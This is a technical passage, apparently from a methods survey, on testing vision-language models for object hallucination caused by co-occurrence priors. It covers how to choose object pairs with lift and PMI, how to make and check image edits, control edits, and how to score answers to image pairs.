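These scores are for requests that name the object. Every model except VisionReasoner did worse when the image was changed than when only the request was changed. Li, Juvekar and colleagues take this to mean that models rely on the context, which still suits the original object. The edit itself could also explain the result, if the generated taxi keeps some of the bus's shape or position.

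Several of these models rarely return an empty mask, which is part of the problem. On a separate test that asks for objects absent from ordinary photographs, LISA-7B, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner all scored about 51% at judging whether the object was there. SESAME, whose training included requests for absent objects, scored 80%. The score of a model that always marks something is poor evidence about co-occurrence, just as it was for the early VLMs that answered "yes" to nearly every question on POPE.

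RobustSeg, which Li, Juvekar and colleagues trained on all four combinations of image and request, improved on SESAME much more when the request was changed than when the image was changed. Its score (lower is better) was 46% below SESAME's for the taxi in the original image, but only 6% below for the bus in the edited image. The smaller gain is uncertain because RobustSeg did slightly worse than SESAME on medium and large objects.

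HalluSegBench can't separate co-occurrence from confusion between similar objects, because it deliberately replaces objects with similar ones. A model that marks the taxi when asked for the bus may have mistaken one vehicle for the other. A test of co-occurrence should use a replacement that looks nothing like the original. If a plate replaces the keyboard and a model asked for the keyboard marks the plate, it has probably mistaken the plate for a keyboard. If it marks bare desk in front of the monitor, the surroundings are a more likely cause. A yes-or-no answer would not distinguish these two errors.

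## Choosing which object to edit and which to ask about

An edited image can reveal a co-occurrence prior only if the objects tested tend to appear together. A keyboard and a monitor are an obvious pair, but a test with hundreds of images needs a rule for choosing pairs, and some common rules produce poor pairs.

### Measuring how closely two objects go together

The usual measures of co-occurrence are calculated from counts of images. Let N be the number of images in a collection, n(a) the number that show object a, and n(a, b) the number that show both a and b. Suppose 600 of 10,000 images show a keyboard, 500 show a mouse and 5,000 show a person. The keyboard appears with a mouse in 300 images and with a person in 330.

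| Measure, where a is the keyboard | Formula | b is the mouse | b is the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint count | n(a, b) | 300 | 330 |
| Probability of b given a | n(a, b) ÷ n(a) | 50% | 55% |
| Probability of a given b | n(a, b) ÷ n(b) | 60% | 6.6% |
| Lift | N × n(a, b) ÷ (n(a) × n(b)) | 10 | 1.1 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log₂(lift) | 3.32 | 0.14 |

The joint count ranks the person first. But half of all the images show a person, so about 300 of the 600 keyboard images would show one even if people and keyboards were unrelated. The actual figure of 330 is only 1.1 times that. A mouse would appear in 30 of the keyboard images by chance, but it appears in 300, which is 10 times as many. Lift is this ratio of actual to expected images, and it ranks the mouse first. PMI gives the same ranking because it is the logarithm of lift. It is zero for unrelated objects, and PMI values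 for several context objects can be added.

Conditional probability depends on which object is given. Given a keyboard, a person is still the most probable companion, because both joint counts are divided by the same 600. For a test question about the keyboard, the relevant probability is that of a keyboard given each companion, which is highest for the mouse. A mouse raises the chance of a keyboard from 6% to 60%, whereas a person raises it only to 6.6%.

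POPE's adversarial sampling ranks absent objects by raw frequency. With these counts, if a photograph showed a keyboard but no mouse or person, the first question would be about a person. A false "yes" would be poor evidence that the model associates people with keyboards, since it may report people in all kinds of scenes. A correct "no" wouldn't rule out associations with keyboards either.

The same problem affects a result in *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about 3D scans of rooms. The objects these models hallucinated most, such as floors, walls and doors, also had the highest probability of appearing given another object. But if nearly every room has a wall, that probability is high whatever the other object is, and the lift is close to 1. The trend could therefore reflect how common the objects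 are overall.

Lift is unreliable for rare objects and has a low ceiling for common ones. A wrist rest that appears in just two images, both with a keyboard, has a lift of 16.7, higher than the mouse's. The person in this example can't have a lift above 2 with any object, even skis that never appear without a skier. A sensible procedure is to require a minimum joint count, rank the remaining pairs by lift, and then check the probability in the direction that the test uses. Zhou and colleagues similarly combined absolute frequencies with co-occurrence probabilities to choose pairs for ReactBench.

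### Where the statistics come from

Counts from dataset annotations are easy to reproduce and are the same for every model. But they describe the annotated dataset, which may differ from the model's training data, and they cover only the labelled classes. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) notes that there is no co-occurrence information for hallucinated objects outside those classes. For example, COCO's 80 classes include neither coffee makers nor coffee beans.

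Object pairs can also come from the model being tested, as in AutoHallusion, which asks it text-only questions. This works for any object with a name. The noise-image experiment in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* suggests that a model's expectations about which objects appear together can be strong. But each model then gets a different test, which makes scores hard to compare.

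*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) instead takes its statistics from descriptions the model has written. It merges synonyms, links objects that appear in the same description, and weights each link by how often the objects appear together. The links can therefore include associations the model has learned but the annotations don't show. However, the weights are raw frequencies, so common objects such as people will again rank too high.

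A third option is image-text similarity. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, turns both images and text into vectors, and a picture's vector lies close to that of a text that fits it. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, compared this with two other ways of choosing absent objects. They used 2,000 photographs from Objects365, a dataset with 365 object classes. For each photograph, they asked about six present objects and the six absent ones that scored highest on one of these measures:

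- **Co-occurrence:** n(p, d) ÷ n(p), where p is a present object and d an absent one.
- **Name similarity:** how close CLIP's vectors for the two objects' names are, as a rough measure of whether the objects look alike.
- **Image-text similarity:** how close CLIP's vector for the absent object's name is to its vector for the photograph.

The rates below follow from the precision and recall that Xie and colleagues report.

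| Model | False "yes", co-occurrence (%) | False "yes", name similarity (%) | False "yes", image-text similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 17.0 | 23.7 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.5 | 22.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.3 | 17.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.0 | 17.0 | 21.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.7 | 20.0 | 24.1 |

Questions about absent objects chosen by image-text similarity misled all six models most often, but that doesn't make similarity the best way to choose objects for a co-occurrence test. An object treated as absent can score highly because something in the photograph looks like it, or because it is there and the annotators missed it. A "yes" for either reason isn't evidence of co-occurrence hallucination.

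The co-occurrence measure may also have caused fewer errors because it is a weak measure of association. For any one present object, dividing by n(p) doesn't change the ranking given by the raw counts, so the measure favours common objects. One printed example includes "person" among the absent objects, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the prior rather than to anything in the image. Their comparison doesn't show whether objects chosen by lift would have caused more errors.

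When Xie and colleagues combined the three sets of absent objects, precision fell to between 55% and 68%. Much of the fall came from asking more questions whose correct answer is "no", though they see it as a sign that the measures find different weaknesses. Adding such questions lowers precision even if the model is no more likely to get each one wrong. The combined test produced 85% to 90% as many false "yes" answers as the three separate tests added together, which suggests that it asked about nearly three times as many absent objects as each separate test.

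Xie and colleagues found that models made more errors when the absent objects came from more of the 365 classes, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a misleading object. Scores from a test with 80 classes and one with 365 therefore aren't directly comparable.

### HalluScope's co-occurrence graph

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, rank absent objects by PMI. They built HalluScope, a benchmark with two sets of 3,000 unedited COCO photographs. One set uses objects from COCO's annotations, and the other uses objects found by Florence-2, a detector with a wider vocabulary. The steps are:

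1. List the objects in each photograph, check them with other models, and drop photographs with fewer than three confirmed objects.
2. Build a graph in which each object is a node and the PMI of two objects is the weight of the line between them.
3. Score each candidate c for a photograph by adding up its links to the objects s that are present: score(c) = Σ max(PMI(c, s), 0).
4. Go down the ranking and take the first candidate that the checks find to be absent. This is the adversarial object.
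5. Choose the present object with the highest PMI to the adversarial object, and draw a random absent object.

In a photograph of a baseball game, the confirmed objects were a belt, sunglasses, a baseball bat, a person and a chair. The highest-ranked absent candidate was a baseball cap. Its closest partner in the picture was the bat, and the random object was a statue.

Adding up the links finds objects that fit the whole scene, but it can count the same evidence twice if two labels describe nearly the same thing. Links with a negative PMI count as zero, so an object that seldom appears with the candidate doesn't lower the candidate's score. The baseball ranking has a power outlet in tenth place, which may be because PMI is unreliable for rare pairs.

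| Model | Random absent object denied, COCO labels (%) | Adversarial object denied, COCO labels (%) | Random absent object denied, detector labels (%) | Adversarial object denied, detector labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.1 | 64.9 | 91.7 | 73.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 85.6 | 61.2 | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.9 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.2 | 81.5 | 94.0 | 79.5 |
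| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.1 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 62.4 |

All five models did worse on adversarial objects than on random ones, by 11 to 37 points. They recognised at least 92% of the objects that were present, so Khayatan and colleagues attribute the extra errors to learned co-occurrence rather than poor vision. This explanation is plausible, but the random and adversarial questions are about different objects, as in POPE.

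Qwen2-VL-7B's lead warrants particular caution because the model helped build the test. When the first check, using the detector Grounding DINO, gave an uncertain result, Qwen2-VL-7B determined whether the object was present. Some objects are therefore in the test because Qwen2-VL-7B had already classified them as absent.

HalluScope's selection would suit a test that edits images, since it supplies both an absent object and the visible object most likely to suggest it. Someone could erase the bat and ask about the cap again. If false "yes" answers about caps became rarer, and a control edit had no such effect, that would be much better evidence that the bat had contributed to those answers.

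### ORIC's unexpected objects

*ORIC* asks about both the unexpected objects that GPT-5 selected and absent objects that would suit the scene, all in unedited photographs. To choose the absent objects, it uses CLIP to find the most similar other photograph, scores the name of each absent object against that second photograph, and takes the highest-scoring ones. For a kitchen without an oven, "oven" may score highly because a similar kitchen has one. Using a second photograph should also reduce the chance that the score comes from a lookalike or an unlabelled object in the first.

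A pilot study took 50 questions from POPE, half about present objects and half about absent ones, and changed only the object in each question, keeping the photographs the same. In a photo of a baseball field, for example, "baseball bat" became "vehicle", which was also present. In a photo of a field with a cow, "truck" became "sheep", which was also absent. Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the new ones.

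*ORIC* concludes that visual difficulty can't explain the drop, because the images were identical. But the objects differed, and a vehicle in the background may be harder to see than a bat. A model that reports a sheep may also have mistaken the cow for one.

In the main benchmark, GPT-5 chose the unexpected present objects and was also one of the models tested. This may partly explain why it missed slightly more of them than Qwen3-VL-8B did. It would be fairer to have a model outside the comparison choose the objects.

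### Four questions for each image pair

A single question about the target can't separate the possible causes of an error. Four questions, each asked before and after the edit, separate several of them. In this example, the editor erases the keyboard from a desk with a monitor:

| Object in the question | Example | Right answer, before → after | What the answers indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Keyboard | Yes → no | "No" before the edit means that the model never recognised the keyboard. "Yes" after it is a hallucination, but the cause is still open. |
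| Context object | Monitor | Yes → yes | "No" both times means that the model may not have recognised the supposed clue. "No" only after the edit suggests damage to the monitor, or that the model had relied on the keyboard to identify it. |
| Absent companion | Printer | No → no | "Yes" suggests an expectation from the scene, and it can't come from traces of a printer. A change to "no" after the edit suggests that the keyboard had contributed. |
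| Unrelated absent object | Umbrella | No → no | "Yes" suggests a general tendency to answer "yes". |

Comparing the keyboard with the printer is especially useful after the edit, because neither is then in the picture and both suit a desk. If a model reports removed keyboards far more often than printers that were never there, something other than the scene may be responsible, such as traces of the edit. The comparison works best if the two objects are similar in size and have a similar lift with the monitor.

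The unrelated object should be about as common overall as the absent companion, because models tend to hallucinate common objects. Suppose the absent companion is a mouse, which appears in 500 of the collection's 10,000 images. A good unrelated object would also appear in about 500 images, of which about 30 show a keyboard, giving it a lift of 1. HalluScope draws its random objects without matching them for frequency, so the gap between its columns may partly reflect how common the objects are.

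The same questions work for an insertion. If the editor adds a monitor to an empty desk, the monitor is the target, the desk is the context object and a keyboard is the absent companion. The answer about the keyboard is the main result.

Each question should mention only one object and be asked in a new conversation. The paper on context-aware similarities found that objects a model has already mentioned may act as clues, as objects in the picture do. In the two cases it reports, 20% and 16% of hallucinated objects were the ones that most often occur with something mentioned earlier in the text. Xie and colleagues also tried listing all the candidate objects in one prompt. With the co-occurrence measure, this lowered precision for five of the six models.

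A question also should not assume the object is present. HalluScope includes questions that do, such as asking what logo is on the baseball cap when the image has no cap. On the set with COCO labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B said the adversarial object was absent 54.6% of the time when asked directly, but it rejected the false assumption in only 6.3% of the questions that assumed the object was present.

### Pairs that can mislead

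For a removal test, the safest choice is a photograph with only one instance of the object, counting reflections and pictures on screens. If a second keyboard lies half hidden under some papers, "yes" is still the correct answer to "Is there a keyboard?" after the editor erases the first. Li and colleagues' POPE avoids this problem because it asks about unedited images. Different labels for the same thing cause a similar problem. In HalluScope's baseball photograph, the highest-ranked candidate was "baseball player", although the list of present objects already included a person.

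**Unannotated objects.** Detectors can find some of the expected objects that annotators missed, but they also detect plausible objects that are absent. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro wrongly detected 45% of the expected but absent objects in *ORIC*, and OWLv2 wrongly detected 19%. In HalluScope, Grounding DINO gave a score of 0.60 to a "handbag" that was actually a shopping bag and only 0.41 to a flag that was present, so no single cut-off would have classified both correctly.

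A person should therefore check that the objects labeled absent really are absent. When people checked 300 of *ORIC*'s questions, they found errors in 2%. Such errors matter more as models improve. GPT-5 answered "yes" for 11.4% of the absent objects in *ORIC*, so if 2% of those labels were wrong, up to about a sixth of its apparent hallucinations could be correct answers.

Pairs in which one object is part of the other need a separate group. An open laptop has a keyboard, so if an editor erases a separate keyboard from a desk but leaves the laptop, "yes" is still a fair answer to "Is there a keyboard?" Co-occurrence counts don't reveal this problem, because annotators may label the laptop and not its keyboard. Questions about these pairs need to name the part exactly, such as "Are there wheels under the skateboard?"

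Some objects really do imply their partners. In the room scans, toilets, sinks and toilet paper always appear together in bathrooms, so someone who sees a photograph of only the toilet can reasonably infer that the room has a sink. "Does this bathroom have a sink?" can be answered by that inference, so "Is a sink visible in the image?" is a clearer question. Some pairs are unsuitable even with careful wording, because the edited image still contains evidence of the missing object, such as a saddled horse in mid-jump with no rider or a hand curled around an erased cup. A model that answers "yes" may be reasonably inferring the object from the pose, and its answer would look exactly like a co-occurrence error.

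## Making the edit and checking that it worked

An edit has to make the intended answer correct. If someone erases a keyboard but leaves a row of keys showing behind the mouse, "yes" is still the right answer to "Is there a keyboard in the image?" If the edit removes the whole keyboard but smears the monitor, the model may answer "no" only because the monitor no longer suggests a keyboard.

### Removing an object

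The first step is to find every instance of the object to be removed. BEAF uses COCO's annotations to erase all the objects of one class, but annotators miss some, so someone should search the picture again. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which examines whether models' explanations mention the objects that influence their answers, counts a removal as correct only if nothing left in the picture could match the description of the removed object. Tests with several images per question need more searching. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from the camera views of self-driving cars, where one truck can appear in several cameras and many frames.

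Each instance then needs a mask marking the pixels for the inpainter to replace. COCO's outlines are polygons that often leave out part of the object, so Moon and colleagues gave COCO's bounding boxes to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which traces the object inside a box, and then enlarged each mask to leave a margin. Xu and colleagues also enlarged their SAM masks for Causal-HalBench, partly because a hole shaped exactly like a skier can influence the shape of whatever fills it.

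The size of the margin is a compromise, as *ObjectDrop* (Winter, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains. An inpainter fills a hole with whatever best suits the surrounding pixels. If the mask fits the keyboard tightly, the keyboard's shadow stays outside it, and another keyboard best suits that shadow. If the mask is wide enough to cover every shadow and reflection, the inpainter has to invent parts of the desk that it could have kept. When Winter and colleagues tried an ordinary inpainting model, it tended to replace the object with a similar one.

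This is a particular danger in a co-occurrence test because the inpainter, like the model being tested, has learned from photographs of desks. It may put a keyboard in front of a monitor even without a shadow to suggest one. The answer key would then list "no" for a picture that contains a keyboard, and the test would count a correct "yes" as a hallucination.

Moon and colleagues used LaMa, a network built for inpainting, to fill the holes. They chose it because it removed objects better in their trials than the diffusion models of the time, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They give no figures for the comparison, and the editors described below are newer options.

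People then sorted the results. Some images were ready to use, some needed repair and some were beyond it. Moon and colleagues show these examples:

| Fault | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mask missed part of the target | Some carrots remained, as did the edges of a person's arm | Repair |
| Shadow remained | The shadow of an erased person or motorcycle | Repair |
| Object too large | The dog still seemed to be lying on the erased sofa | Discard |
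| Too little background to copy from | An erased table still looked like a table | Discard |

In the last stage, annotators removed shadows, afterimages and fragments from the images by hand. SAM traces an object but not its shadow, so the automatic stage could not have removed the shadows by itself.

Moon and colleagues use a cat's tail to explain why small remains of a removed object matter. If the tail still sticks out from behind a cushion, anyone can tell that there is a cat, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. If only the cat's shadow remains, "no" is the right answer because the cat is no longer visible, but the shadow could still prompt a "yes". In either case, a "yes" is not good evidence that the model expected a cat because of the sofa.

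### Inserting an object

The simplest way to insert a monitor is to cut one out of another photo and paste it onto the desk. The pasted object is certain to be a monitor, and every pixel outside it stays the same. But it keeps the lighting of its original photo and casts no shadow on the desk. It may also have a hard edge or be the wrong size for its distance from the camera. If a model then fails to report the monitor, the reason may be that it looks pasted on.

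A pasted cut-out also covers objects that should be in front of it. For example, a monitor pasted towards the back of a desk will cover a mug that should partly hide it. The builder can fix this by pasting the mug back on top. Any context object that the test asks about must stay visible, so the builder should compare the pasted object's mask with the masks of the other objects and reject placements that overlap them.

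The alternative is to generate the object in place, as Xu and colleagues did with their bear on skis. The lighting usually fits better because the inpainter can adapt the object to the scene, but the builder has less control over the contents of the picture. Xu and colleagues warn that the new object may blend unnaturally into the background. A generator prompted to paint a monitor on a bare desk may also add a keyboard, which would ruin a test of whether the model hallucinates one. A narrow mask around the monitor reduces this risk.

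A third way is to paste in a cut-out of the object and have a model add only its shadow and reflection, so the object's appearance doesn't change. The next two editors work this way.

### What newer editors change

Winter and colleagues trained ObjectDrop, a diffusion model, on 2,500 pairs of photographs. For each pair, a photographer put a camera on a tripod and photographed a scene before and after taking one object away. The two pictures differ in the object and its effects on the scene, so the model can learn to remove shadows and reflections that lie outside the mask. The model also receives the original pixels under the mask, whereas most inpainters are given only grey there. This helps with transparent objects and imperfect masks.

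Winter and colleagues showed 50 people object removals on 30 images each. The viewers preferred ObjectDrop to Emu Edit, which edits pictures from written instructions, in 64.1% of comparisons, and to MGIE, a similar system, in 86.5%. They still preferred Emu Edit about a third of the time, so a builder needs to inspect the edits even when a tool does well on average.

Adding shadows proved harder than removing them, and 2,500 pairs were too few to train a model to do it. Winter and colleagues therefore used their removal model to erase objects and their shadows from a large collection of photographs, then pasted only the objects back. This gave 350,000 pictures of objects without shadows. A model trained first to recover the original photographs from these pictures, and then on the real pairs, can add the missing shadow to a pasted object. It doesn't adjust the object itself, so a lamp photographed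 from above will look wrong on a desk photographed from the side. The shadows can also look convincing but fall in the wrong direction.

Photographs taken the same way can make up a small test without any inpainting. Someone can photograph a desk with a keyboard, remove the keyboard and photograph the desk again. Winter and colleagues set aside 100 such pairs to test their editor. The method is slow and doesn't work for a bus or a building, but it leaves no doubt about what the second picture contains.

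*CrimEdit* combines three tasks in one model. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CrimEdit*, trained it on pairs of pictures with and without an object, and it learned one setting for removal and another for insertion. At each step it makes a prediction with both settings and pushes the result away from the one it doesn't want:

- removal: (1 + w) × removal prediction − w × insertion prediction
- insertion: (1 + w) × insertion prediction − w × removal prediction

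A larger w gives a stronger effect. For removal, a w of about 1.5 worked well, although the gain was small. On 100 difficult images, one measure of similarity between the edited image and a real photograph of the scene without the object rose from 98.40 to 98.52. On an easier set, it hardly changed.

For insertion, w controls how much shadow the object casts. When Jeon and colleagues raised w from 1.2 to 2.5, the average share of the picture in shadow grew from 0.34% to 0.78%. The size of the shadow therefore depends partly on the builder's judgment, which is best guided by the other shadows in the photograph.

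CrimEdit can also move an object by applying the removal setting in one place and the insertion setting in another, which allows an extra check on a removal test. If the keyboard moves to the other end of the desk, the editor fills the same hole as it would for a removal, but the right answer to "Is there a keyboard?" is still "yes".

For their difficult images, Jeon and colleagues chose ones with large masks, repeated patterns, and complex shadows and reflections. These are still the cases to inspect most closely. For example, an editing model asked to erase one window from a row of identical windows may well paint another in its place.

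### A comparison of three removal tools

Manalu and colleagues needed an editor for their driving scenes and compared three. RORem and ObjectClear edit single images, while DiffuEraser works on video. Five people each rated 100 results from one to five. They first judged whether the edited frame looked real without having seen the original, and then answered three more questions with the two side by side. The average ratings were:

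| What the raters judged | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of the edited frame alone | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Removal of the object and quality of the fill | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Removal of shadows, reflections and other effects | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Preservation of the rest of the frame | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

ObjectClear can edit outside the mask to remove an object's effects, which probably explains its lead on the third question. The result is a reasonable guide for street scenes but weaker as a general ranking, because the 100 results were divided among three tools and all came from driving footage. Test builders also need to know how often a tool fails outright, which is hard to tell from an average.

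Even with the best-rated tool, Manalu and colleagues corrected the masks by hand and inspected the finished frames. They rejected a scene if the object was still visible, if the edit had left evidence that identified it, or if the frame had a substantial flaw. In one case, the editor had erased a vehicle but left the red glare of its taillights on the road. A person would infer a car from that glare, and a model might too.

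When given the accepted frames, the driving models no longer cited the removed objects in their written reasoning. This is encouraging evidence that the edits worked, but it doesn't contradict the high error rates on BEAF, because nobody asked the driving models directly whether the objects were there, and a stopped truck is much harder to predict from a road than a keyboard is from a desk.

### Checking the pixels that changed

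An editor that follows written instructions may change the wrong thing, since it has no mask to keep it in place. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* uses an editor of this type, Qwen-Image-Edit, and checks afterwards where the picture changed. A VLM first names a small object that could be removed. The editor removes it, and a program compares the two images in greyscale, smooths out isolated specks and marks the pixels that differ. Call this the change mask, C. Grounding DINO and SAM separately find the named object in the original, which gives the object mask, D. The program applies two tests:

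- changed share = |C| ÷ all pixels, which must not exceed 20%
- overlap = |C ∩ D| ÷ |C|, which must be at least 50%

Suppose an image has 800,000 pixels and the editor changed 40,000 of them, 30,000 of which lie on the keyboard. The changed share is 5% and the overlap is 75%, so the edit passes.

These tests catch an editor that redraws the whole room or removes a lamp when asked for a keyboard. They can't show that the keyboard has gone. If it covers 60,000 pixels and the editor erased only 15,000 at one end, the overlap is a perfect 100%, with three-quarters of the keyboard still on the desk. A third measure would catch this:

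coverage = |C ∩ D| ÷ |D|

Here it would be only 25%. But coverage can't detect when the editor has replaced a keyboard with a different one, because those pixels have changed too. The overlap test can also reject a correct edit. If an object casts a shadow larger than itself, removing both changes more pixels outside the object than on it.

Human checks still found faults in the accepted edits. In a random sample of 141, the edit and its description were both correct in 124 (87.9%). In a second check, three people judged 60 pairs, and most of them agreed that the object was gone in 58. The first check had a lower pass rate partly because it also required an accurate description. Even the second check's failure rate, about 3%, could distort the score of a model that rarely hallucinates, as wrong labels can in *ORIC*.

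### Human judges, detectors and CLIP

For a yes-or-no test, the most direct check is to ask people the test's question. They should first see the edited image without the original, as the raters in the driving study did, because someone who knows where the keyboard was will look for it there. If they answer "yes", they should point to what they saw. A second look with both images side by side is better for finding damage to the monitor. People are poor at spotting the faint texture an inpainter leaves, so a patch of desk can look perfect to them and still differ from the rest in ways that affect a model.

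Object detectors are cheaper than human reviewers and aren't affected by fatigue, but they can miss faint traces and sometimes report plausible objects that are absent. A detection is therefore a good reason to look at an image again before deciding whether to discard it.

CLIP similarity is the hardest of the checks to interpret. Moon and colleagues cropped each photograph to the target's bounding box and measured how well the crop matched the text "a photo of" followed by the object's name. The average score fell from 53.7 to 47.9 after removal. Xu and colleagues did much the same for their replacements. Their score fell from 26.5 to 22.4 for the replaced object and rose from 20.6 to 27.5 for the new one. The two studies appear to use different scales, so only the changes within each study are meaningful.

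An empty patch of desk doesn't score zero for "keyboard", so a fall from 53.7 to 47.9 isn't necessarily a failed removal, even though nearly nine-tenths of the score is left. Without knowing what an empty patch scores, nobody can tell whether 47.9 means that the objects are gone or that half of each one remains. Causal-HalBench gives a rough idea of that score. The names of its replacement objects scored 20.6 on the original photographs, where those objects were absent. The names of the replaced objects scored 22.4 after the edit, which is close, although the names differ and some may score higher than others regardless of the picture.

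An average can also hide failures, because it still falls when nine removals are perfect and the tenth leaves the object untouched. Even after a perfect removal, the score can stay high because the crop includes some of the surroundings. In most of the ten BEAF pairs whose scores fell least, the removed object was a person. An object detector no longer found anyone in those edited images, and Moon and colleagues conclude that CLIP often hallucinates people.

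A better way to use CLIP is to collect crops from photographs of desks that never had a keyboard and measure their scores for "keyboard". If an edited crop scores well above that range, a person should inspect it and decide whether to keep the image. Many VLMs use CLIP as their image encoder, and the test is meant to find cases where the scene misleads that encoder, among others. Discarding every image in which CLIP still gives "keyboard" a high score would remove those cases.

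### Control edits

None of these checks can rule out traces that affect only the model, so a test also needs edits that should change nothing. For a removed keyboard, there are three useful kinds:

1. **No-change pass.** Run the photograph through the same editor with an instruction to keep everything as it is. This measures the effect of redrawing the picture.
2. **Empty patch.** Move the keyboard's mask to a bare part of the desk and inpaint it there. This adds the effect of filling a hole of the same size and shape.
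3. **Unrelated removal.** Erase something of similar size that has no particular tie to keyboards or monitors, such as a water bottle. This adds the effect of an object disappearing.

For an inserted monitor, the equivalent control is to paste in an unrelated object of similar size, such as a potted plant, using the same method. Every control image should go through the same resizing, compression and inspection as the main edit. A control that skips the human repairs could look rougher than the image it is meant to match.

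The chain-of-thought study ran a no-change pass on 500 photographs. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to say whether each picture supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither:

| Order of the reply | Answers changed after a no-change pass (%) | Answers changed after a removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| Explanation, then answer | 8.0 | 13.8 |

The study correctly concludes that traces of editing alone don't explain the effect of removal, but these traces can still have a large effect. When the model wrote an explanation before answering, an editing pass that removed nothing changed more than half as many answers as a removal did. Some of those changes may come from small differences in the explanation that carry over into the answer.

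Removing an unrelated object is a stricter control than the no-change pass. In the same study, a language model sorted the removed objects by whether they were related to the statement. The effect size, half the sum of the changes in the answers' probabilities, ranges from 0 to 1. With the answer given first, the effect averaged 0.035 for the no-change pass, about 0.053 for unrelated objects and 0.122 for related ones. The comparison is rough because the figures don't all cover the same photographs and the sorting was automatic, but it suggests that a builder who used only the no-change pass would underestimate how much an irrelevant edit can change the answers.

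### What rejection does to the sample

Careful checking leaves fewer images, and those left are no longer typical. The chain-of-thought study kept 35.5% of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 41.1% of 6,000 from another. It had specified small objects before rejecting any candidates. BEAF excluded objects that were too large or had too little background around them, and some that were badly occluded.

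The edits that pass the checks mostly involve small or medium-sized objects that stand apart from their neighbours on a simple background. This can bias the results either way. Small objects are harder for an image encoder, so a model may guess from the scene more often, but a plain background makes it easier to see that nothing is there. Objects that touch their usual companions, such as a rider on a horse or a pan on a stove, are hard to remove cleanly, so these edits tend to fail the checks. These pairs may well have the strongest associations.

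The builder should record the class, size and overlap of every candidate, along with the reason for each rejection. If 80% of the keyboard candidates pass but only 20% of the oven candidates do, an average over all the images mostly reflects keyboards. Reporting results separately for each class will show this, and repairing a few difficult ovens by hand may be more useful than adding another hundred easy keyboards. The builder should decide which images to keep before anyone runs the models under test, so that the models' answers can't influence the choice.

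## Scoring answers to image pairs

Once the edited images have passed their checks, the model answers the same polling question about each original and its edited copy. When the edit removes the object in the question, the right answers are "yes" and then "no". These are invented results for 100 such pairs:

| Answer before removal | Answer after removal | Pairs | Name in BEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
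| Yes | No | 50 | True Understanding |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | Stubbornness, "yes" both times |
| No | No | 15 | Stubbornness, "no" both times |
| No | Yes | 5 | Ignorance |

All the usual scores come from these four counts:

| Score | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired accuracy | 50 ÷ 100 | 50.0 |
| Yes rate before removal (recall) | (50 + 30) ÷ 100 | 80.0 |
| Yes rate after removal | (30 + 5) ÷ 100 | 35.0 |
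| Accuracy | (80 + 65) ÷ 200 | 72.5 |
| Precision | 80 ÷ (80 + 35) | 69.6 |
| F1 | 2 × 80 ÷ (2 × 80 + 35 + 20) | 74.4 |
| Persistence rate | 30 ÷ (50 + 30) | 37.5 |

One paper could report 74% for this model and another 50%, and both would be describing the same answers.

The names of the scores are also confusing. BEAF's True Understanding and what He and colleagues call acc+ in ROHE are both paired accuracy, the share of pairs about a removed object that a model answers "yes" before the removal and "no" after it. ROHE's plain "acc" is the yes rate before removal, not ordinary accuracy. MME, a general test of VLMs, also has an accuracy+, but it involves no edited images. *Mask What Matters* describes it as the share of images for which a model answers both of two questions correctly.

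Moon and colleagues also calculate BEAF's "F1" in an unusual way, as the harmonic mean of True Understanding and 100 minus indecision. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 48.5 on this measure and 73.7 on the ordinary F1 for the whole dataset. Indecision was 5% to 7% for all six models, so BEAF's version ranks them in the same order as True Understanding does.

### How the scores are related

A "yes" before removal belongs to either True Understanding (TU) or Stubbornness with "yes" both times (SB). A "yes" after removal belongs to either that same Stubbornness or Ignorance (IG). Therefore:

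- yes rate before = TU + SB
- yes rate after = SB + IG
- yes rate before − yes rate after = TU − IG

True Understanding minus Ignorance should equal the drop in the yes rate, which gives a quick check for mistakes in a results table. In the invented set, both are 45 points (50 − 5 and 80 − 35). For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Moon and colleagues report a True Understanding of 32.6% and an Ignorance of 0.1%, a difference of 32.5 points. The model's yes rate fell by the same amount, from 93.9% to 61.4%. The figures for the other five models agree to within 0.1 points, as expected after rounding.

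Ignorance was below 1% for all six models, so their True Understanding nearly equals the fall in the yes rate. Two separate yes rates can also set limits on paired accuracy when a paper doesn't report it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO training photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 95.4% of the objects in the originals and 51.0% of those under the patches. Its paired accuracy must therefore be between 44.4%, the difference between those rates, and 49.0%, the share of patched images it answered correctly.

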